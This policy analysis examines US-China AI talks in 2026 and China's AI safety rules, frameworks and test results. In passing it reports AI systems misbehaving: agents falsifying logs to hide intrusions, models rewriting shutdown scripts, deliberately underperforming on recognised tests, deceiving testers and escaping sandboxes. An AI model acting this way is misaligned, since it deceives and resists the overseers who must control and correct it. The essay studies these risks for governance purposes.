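At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy for its own weapons in 2022. The statement was useful because both governments published it, but it set up no inspections and required neither leader to give up anything he was known to want. In Fearon's terms, it was closer to cheap talk, meaning statements a government loses nothing by making, than to a costly signal.

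When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). China gave a warmer account of the talks, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) describes a dialogue held that month as the two countries' first on AI, although officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024.

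At the summit, China and the United States agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording from a White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese wording.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
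| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A "dialogue on artificial intelligence" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Emergency contact | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI-related incidents" |

The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but Xinhua did not mention it. More importantly, the two governments wanted different things from the talks. Two days after Xinhua's report, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called for the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot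 be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side of the talks, was more specific on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings but warned that Americans should have "no illusions" about their differences with China. A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

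Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

Trump went further the next day, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military actions by itself, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action,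 Bessent Says*.

The military understanding is much broader than the nuclear statement of 2024, but the evidence for it is weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how compliance would be monitored. The two armies could both claim to obey it while disagreeing about what counts as a "major" action.

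The Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen thinks delay suited Beijing. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), he gives its goal at the year's three summits as "keep dragging things out and keep talking". He was speaking about US-China relations in general, but his reading fits the AI talks as well as the hopeful reading does. Neither China nor the United States gave up much in any of these agreements.

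### Why an incident channel needs rules at home

Paul Triolo, the China specialist at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

His point follows from the steps a warning would require. Suppose an agent built by a Chinese company breaks into an American hospital's computers. Before Beijing can warn Washington, the company has to notice the break-in, report it to a regulator and give enough technical detail for the regulator to judge the danger. If the company is allowed to keep the accident secret, Beijing may never learn of it, however sincere the two presidents are. The company may also learn of the accident late, because agents can hide what they did, as the ones that broke into Hugging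 Face did by falsifying logs.

This is the most convincing version of Kodama's second reason, because it doesn't require Washington to judge China's intentions. A reporting rule is cheap, and without one China may be unable to do what it has promised. China already requires companies to report some serious cybersecurity incidents, but an AI system could behave dangerously inside a laboratory without causing such an incident.

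US reporting rules also have gaps. California's SB 53 requires companies to report to the state's emergency office, not to the federal government, and in most cases gives them 15 days. That could be far too slow for a warning about an agent that is still spreading. If China set a shorter deadline and had companies report directly to the national government, it would be in a good position to ask Washington to do the same.

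The two governments also need to agree on what counts as an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. An official who received an alert would need to know at once which had happened.

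Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed shared terms for AI risks. A glossary would be easy to produce and would prove nothing about either country's intentions. But the two governments use different names for AI itself, and China's uses *anquan* for both safety and security, so either could easily misread a hurried warning from the other.

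A channel can also fail because one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks that an AI channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

The first alerts China sent would be evidence of its intentions. A government that wanted only to appear cooperative would be unlikely to report a dangerous failure in an unreleased Chinese model, because doing so would risk embarrassment and perhaps new American controls. A report of an accident that foreigners had already discovered would reveal little.

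### Whether Washington would respond

Trump has claimed that China has no comparable restrictions on AI. This is wrong if he means rules of any kind, since Chinese companies must register chatbots and test them for banned content. The claim is more plausible if he means binding limits on catastrophic risks, in which case China could counter it by adopting a rule on dangerous capabilities.

But that may not be his real reason for resisting limits on American companies. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after the September summit he told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said that a country in the lead does not "open it up" to its rival, and put the American lead at a year or more, which is longer than most of the 2026 estimates. A president who believes his country is far ahead has little reason to give up any of that lead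 in exchange for Chinese promises, even credible ones.

Trump's talk of joint guardrails in November suggests that his position can change. KJZZ reports that the change came as he faced growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The timing suggests that these domestic problems were more likely to have caused the change than anything Chinese regulators had done. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had worked on the National Security Council, said at a panel discussion that September's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship would allow.

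Even a small chance of influencing Washington could justify a cheap rule. Suppose that China faces a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, that American systems account for three quarters of it and that new American precautions would remove a tenth of the American share. With L still at $20 trillion, those precautions would be worth $30 billion to China. If a Chinese rule made them one percentage point more likely, this effect alone would be worth $300 million, three times the rule's assumed cost. These numbers are invented, and a rule that foreigners ignored would bring none of this benefit.

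The rule could have an effect even if it did not persuade Trump. When opponents object that China would race ahead, members of Congress who want to regulate AI could point to a Chinese rule that foreign institutes had checked. Trump also has only about two years left in office. If China began enforcing such a rule in early 2027, his successor would have two years of evidence about whether Beijing was serious about the rule.

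## What Chinese regulators and companies have done

By November 2026, China required developers to test their chatbots for subversive content, discrimination and unfair dealing before offering them to the public. None of the main published rules required them to check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If such tests are cheap and would help protect China, one would expect the government to have required them already.

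China's slowness is evidence against the forecast that self-interest will lead the state to adopt safety measures, but other governments have been slow too. California's law on frontier AI took effect only in January 2026, New York's will follow in January 2027, and the United States has no comprehensive federal law. China differs in that its technical committees have written extensively about catastrophic dangers since 2024, but little of that work has become binding.

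### Rules and standards

| Instrument | Date | Force | Catastrophic dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Binding | None by name |
| Security standard GB/T 45654-2025 | April 2025 | Recommended, but needed for registration | Apparently none |
| Emergency guidelines for generative AI | September 2025 | Guidance | AI-generated cyberattacks |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | October 2025 | Binding | AI risks in general |
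| Guidelines for AI agents | May 2026 | Joint guidelines from three agencies | "Operational loss of control" |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | Weapons-grade hacking, deception, loss of control |
| Export controls on AI | October 2026 | Draft, with registration already compulsory | Hacking, sandbox escape, self-replication |
| Safety standard for AI agents | Being drafted | Mandatory once issued | Not yet known |

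The Interim Measures are the core of the system. According to Zhang and colleagues, to register a model, a company must show that it upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable. The 2025 standard turns these aims into tests for 31 risks. The "T" in its name means it is only recommended, but in practice it works much like a binding standard because a company must pass its two steps before offering a model to the public.

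The standard's February 2024 draft had a passage on self-replication and biological or chemical weapons, which seems not to have survived. Zhang and colleagues cite it only as a precedent from a draft, and want TC260 to revive it in a new standard. The passage would have done little by itself, because a regulator cannot fail a model on an instruction to "pay close attention" to a danger. But the drafters had evidently thought of these dangers by early 2024, so the omission in 2025 is harder to attribute to ignorance.

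The amended Cybersecurity Law adds language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on overseeing AI security. The wording is general enough that officials could use it to justify tests for dangerous capabilities, but it does not require such tests. TC260's more detailed emergency guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of user prompts and model responses. They mainly help companies respond to emergencies in services that are already running.

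Regulators moved much faster when a risky product reached government offices. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. In February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that the agent might take unauthorised actions if someone misled it or took it over. In March the national computer emergency centre warned that it could misunderstand a user and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators then restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security. The restrictions protected the state's own data and did not require developers to test their models, but they show that Chinese regulators can act against a visible danger within a couple of months.

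In May the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines for AI agents in general. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to notice, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. A duty to improve is hard to enforce unless somebody sets a level to reach, which the mandatory standard might do. The Standard reports that China has begun drafting it, and that Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, believes it would be the first of its kind in the world.

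The strongest language is in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, a day after Chen Yixin's essay. It warns that a model may acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it and hide what it can do. It describes models that rewrote a shutdown script to keep working, and others that deliberately did worse once they recognised a test. Another model broke out of its isolated environment and entered real outside systems to get a better test score. The preface says that AI which repeatedly improves itself could develop faster than people can predict or control.

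The framework also calls for research into common norms on catastrophic AI risks but does not set any. In the same passage, TC260 makes innovation and development the first priority. Like the two earlier versions, the framework is not binding.

### An export rule that names the dangers

The closest thing to a binding rule on catastrophic capabilities is in the export controls that two ministries proposed on 16 October. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, and would ban the export of some and require a licence for the others. The export ban would cover AI with a high success rate at writing and running malicious code, evading security software, escaping sandboxes or replicating itself.

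A company could still build such a system and use it in China, so the draft would keep a dangerous capability from foreigners but leave people in China exposed to any accident there. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) classifies the controls on hacking as mainly protecting state security and those on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property. Neither aim is to prevent Chinese AI from escaping its operators' control.

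The rule could still lead to safety tests. A company can't know whether the ban covers its model unless it measures how often the model escapes a sandbox or copies itself. Such a test would be nearly the same as the dangerous capability evaluations that Zhang and colleagues propose. The draft also defines a frontier model in a way that regulators could reuse in a domestic testing rule. A model needs a licence if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above two trillion parameters in October. None had reached 10²⁶ operations, and the largest had used about a fifth of that.

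Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. ChinaTalk points out that companies must largely judge for themselves whether to report transfers made without a contract, which may include publishing a model's weights. A developer with a dangerous model would then decide for itself whether to tell the government about it.

The draft may lead some developers to release models less carefully. It does not cover technology that is already public, so a developer with a very large model has a reason to publish the weights before the rule takes effect. A government mainly worried about catastrophic misuse would have tried to avoid this incentive, perhaps by requiring a safety test for any large model released in the meantime.

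### What companies have promised and published

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and publish a framework for managing them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were the three Chinese signatories. According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the three had published a framework by December 2025, and neither had five of the other 17 companies. This is discouraging, but three companies are too few to prove that Chinese developers keep such promises less often.

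The pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 committed them to test models for safety before release and throughout each model's life, including by red-teaming and by checking whether the model behaves as its developer intends. In July 2025, companies signed an updated version at a session convened by CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI institutions. Five of these companies had not signed in December. The signatories promised to pay more attention to the abuse of AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues think may refer to catastrophic misuse.

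Concordia AI surveyed 13 Chinese developers and found that only three had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking in 2025, but did not release the results. Zhang and colleagues also cite a comparison of more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents, which found that American companies define dangerous capabilities and test for them, while Chinese companies acknowledge the practice but have not adopted it systematically.

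The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, makes stronger recommendations, and employees of some Chinese companies contributed to it. It recommends that developers evaluate dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, set thresholds in advance, and keep the means to shut a system down. The contributors include employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, but nobody from DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot AI or Zhipu. Some contributors only supplied comments, and the report does not represent any company's position.

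The same report examined 24 countries and concluded that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. China is therefore not alone in lacking one of the cheapest measures. The report also treats fraud, false information and attacks on critical systems as the most pressing dangers, and says that people still understand too little about what could trigger a catastrophe.

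### How Chinese models do in outside tests

When a company keeps its results secret, outsiders can test the model themselves. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as office agents. Each agent had a set of files in an isolated workspace and tools to list, read and write them. A simulated colleague first asked for harmless edits and later for a dangerous one, such as weakening a safety rule. The agent failed if it made the dangerous edit, whatever it said about the request.

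ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite failed more than 80 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did worse, at 92.9 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 20.5 per cent. The average failure rate was 44.4 per cent. In the scenarios that tested for loss of control, the failure rate rose to 93.3 per cent, and every model failed at least 70 per cent of the time.

The worst model was American, so these results do not support a simple contrast between careless Chinese companies and careful American ones. They also concern small, cheap models, and ByteDance's best model might do better. But ByteDance would probably have noticed the weakness if it had tested Seed 2.0 Lite thoroughly as an agent. Colville reports that the company has since expanded its safety testing.

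There is less evidence about the most capable Chinese models. Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox at AISI and GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox, but it is unclear from either result whether the developer had run the same test before release and decided to go ahead, or had never run it.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a detailed guide for developers written by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI in July 2025, sets two kinds of limit. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches it adds protections and oversight before continuing. A red line marks an unacceptable danger, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or public release.

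Before training, a developer estimates the planned model's abilities from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. The developer then tests the finished model before release and monitors it afterwards. For biology, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the framework names two sets of test questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, that help developers judge how close a model is to crossing it. The framework also sets thresholds for hacking and loss of control.

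The laboratory and Concordia AI published a second version in July 2026 that also has red lines for chemical weapons and large-scale manipulation. But many of its precautions depend on the developer controlling the model. For example, checks on customers' identities and filters on their questions stop working once a company publishes the weights.

### The open-weight framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is intended to solve this problem. Concordia AI and Zhipu produced it together in November. It applies only to open-weight models that are close to the frontier in some dangerous field.

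Tse and colleagues mainly recommend that developers test the most dangerous version of a model that somebody else could make from it. Before release, the developer should retrain the model to remove its safeguards, measure what it can do, and compare the result with tools that are already available, because a model adds little danger if existing tools can do the same things. Since anyone can alter published weights, they want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

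The result places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even if someone retrains the model for harm | Publish the weights with documentation |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Release in stages, limit access to vetted users or offer an online service first |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release |

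Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. In August 2026 Zhipu first let selected security partners examine the model, then offered wider access online, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time to prepare, but it did not remove the model's hacking capabilities.

For open weights, the paper favours filtering dangerous material out of the training data. A user cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never had, and models trained on filtered data have resisted malicious retraining far better without doing worse on unrelated tasks. Making a model forget what it has already learned is much less reliable, and researchers have undone some attempts by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even with filtering, a user can still give the model dangerous information to work with.

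The framework's list of risks covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes loss of control more likely than keeping them private, and they promise to add loss of control to the list if such evidence appears. However, they adopt the Shanghai framework's red lines, which include loss of control.

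Their reason is not convincing. They also argue that a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, monitor its copies or stop users from stripping out its safeguards. These problems would make it harder to stop an agent that had escaped its operator. With a closed model, the company could at least shut down its own servers, though that would not stop an agent that had already copied its weights elsewhere. There may be no evidence of an actual case, but the framework is meant to prepare for dangers before they happen.

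Neither framework binds developers. The Shanghai laboratory offers its framework as an example, and the open-weight document consists of recommendations. Zhipu's part in writing the latter suggests that at least one leading company takes the matter seriously. But the document does not list the tests Zhipu's next model must pass or the results that would stop a release, so it does not replace the company policy that Zhipu promised in Seoul.

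### Who could run the tests

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Its experts include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. It started work in February 2025 with an event alongside the AI summit in Paris.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the China AI Safety and Development Association mainly represented China abroad and advised the government at home. Unlike the British institute, it did not appear to have the structure to test frontier models itself. It is a network of existing bodies, so the government did not have to choose one of them to lead. Its listed address and telephone number belong to Tsinghua University. Its leaders say credibly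 that they have the government's support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

Some members of the network do test models. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, examined 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get a model to write complete attack code, which comes close to a dangerous capability evaluation. The government could therefore start a testing programme without building an institute from scratch, although Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of Chinese evaluations is sometimes unclear.

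The content rules are better evidence of what the state can demand. According to the Kyrgyz news agency 24.KG, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, rules that took effect in November 2025 require companies to check their training data until at least 96 per cent of it counts as safe. Before launch, a chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions meant to draw out forbidden answers. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped to prepare the rules. Over three months, regulators also removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content.

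A state that can impose all these requirements can also order a safety test, but the pass mark would have to be stricter. A chatbot that answers one forbidden political question in 20 does limited damage, and censors can delete what it wrote. A model that gave usable instructions for a pathogen one time in 20 would be very dangerous, because a terrorist could keep asking. The state would also need different experts, because its censors cannot tell whether a laboratory method would work.

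### Local officials and bad news

Ordering tests is easier than making sure people report the results honestly. In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, the American analysts Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued that China's record of accidents and mishandled crises made an AI disaster more likely there.

The SARS outbreak is the best-known case. The disease appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, but officials told the public very little until February 2003. In early April the health minister said Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then told journalists that one hospital there had 60. On 20 April the government dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the city's official count rose from 37 to 339.

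The government later built an online system that let hospitals report infections directly to the national disease centre. It did not prevent a similar failure in Wuhan at the end of 2019, when local officials discouraged reports and police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues about a new illness. A reporting system is of little use if people expect to be punished for using it. An engineer at an AI company might hesitate to report a problem for the same reason, particularly if the company's success has become a matter of national pride.

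Local governments have other reasons to ignore safety problems. In 2008 the dairy company Sanlu told officials in the city of Shijiazhuang that its milk powder was contaminated, and they waited more than a month, until after the Beijing Olympics, to pass the warning on. Six babies died and about 300,000 fell ill. During a national campaign for cleaner air from 2013 to 2017, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors. A city that owes jobs and prestige to an AI company might also help it pass a safety test.

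The record is better in nuclear power, where Chinese stations have a good reputation for safety. Technically competent national regulators oversee them, and international inspectors visit. Frontier AI also has few developers, so the central government could inspect a dozen companies itself rather than rely on local officials, as it did for thousands of foam manufacturers.

Central control does not guarantee honest reporting or consistent enforcement, however. In 2003 a national minister gave the false figures for Beijing. If the leadership wanted to show that Chinese AI was safe, a central laboratory might be as reluctant to report a failure as any city government. Enforcement in China also tends to come in campaigns, with close attention for a few months and much less afterwards, but tests for dangerous capabilities are useful only if every new frontier model goes through them.

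These weaknesses lower the benefit of a Chinese safety rule more than they raise its cost. If local officials or companies concealed half of the dangerous results, the rule would prevent about half as much harm. The benefit in the earlier example was 100 times the cost, so the measure would still be well worth adopting. The weaknesses therefore do little to explain why China has not adopted it.

### Four explanations

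Four other explanations are more plausible, and each predicts something different about what China will do next.

| Explanation | What to expect next |
|---|---|
| Officials think the danger is remote | Rules that follow visible accidents, mainly with agents and hacking, and no tests for biological weapons |
| They fear falling behind the United States | Quick tests at most, and no power to block a leading model |
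| Institutions are slow | A mandatory standard for agents, then dangerous capability tests when TC260 revises the 2025 standard |
| Companies already comply in secret | More models with dangerous skills removed, unexplained delays and eventually leaked or published results |

Chinese regulators have often acted only after something went wrong, as we would expect if they thought a catastrophe was unlikely. They restricted OpenClaw after it had spread through government offices, and Wang Lihong warned about sandbox escapes after some had occurred. AI has not yet caused a disaster involving biological weapons, and the standard that companies must meet seems to no longer cover them. TC260's warnings are weak evidence against the view that regulators think a catastrophe is unlikely, because its drafters do not decide which tests the state orders.

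Fear of falling behind is a good explanation for why no rule lets regulators keep a dangerous model off the market, but a weaker one for why no rule requires safety tests. It fits the treatment of open weights, where limits would lose Chinese companies users and influence. It also fits *The Wall Street Journal*'s account, in which Beijing tries not to press its AI industry too hard. CNA reports that the state-run *China Daily* described American calls to moderate development as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. But the government already makes companies sift their training data and run thousands of test questions to protect political control, and a few more days of tests would add little to that burden.

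Slow institutions certainly play a part, but procedure is usually slow because nobody powerful is pressing for speed. TC260 took 20 months after the Interim Measures to issue the national standard that supports them. Chinese regulators often begin with guidance, turn it into a recommended standard and later make it mandatory, so rules on catastrophic risk may be at an early stage of the same process. But by November 2026, 26 months had passed since the first AI Safety Governance Framework, six months longer than the content standard took. And the ministries made companies register AI exports the same day they announced the draft.

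Chinese companies may be complying in secret, telling regulators much more than they tell the public. This explanation is the hardest to test. DeepSeek's undisclosed evaluations, GLM-5.3's staged release, and the efforts of Tencent and Moonshot AI to reduce their models' hacking skills all support it. But if every large developer were running good tests, outsiders should find fewer surprises. The government would also have a reason to publicise the tests, since it wants other countries to believe its offers of cooperation. A few companies probably do test in secret, but a secret national requirement is unlikely.

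The record best fits a combination of low concern among top leaders and slow procedure. Leaders who consider a catastrophe possible but remote would let committees study it, approve language about human control, and act urgently only on dangers that have already appeared. If this explanation is right, a serious accident with a Chinese model would probably change policy faster than another warning from abroad.

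The mandatory standard for agents should help distinguish between these explanations. If it requires developers to test for self-replication and lets regulators stop a release, fear of falling behind is a weaker obstacle than it appears. If it covers only permissions and record-keeping, that would suggest officials still see agents mainly as a data security problem. And if the leading companies met a demanding standard within weeks and had years of test results ready to hand over, some of them must have been complying in secret.
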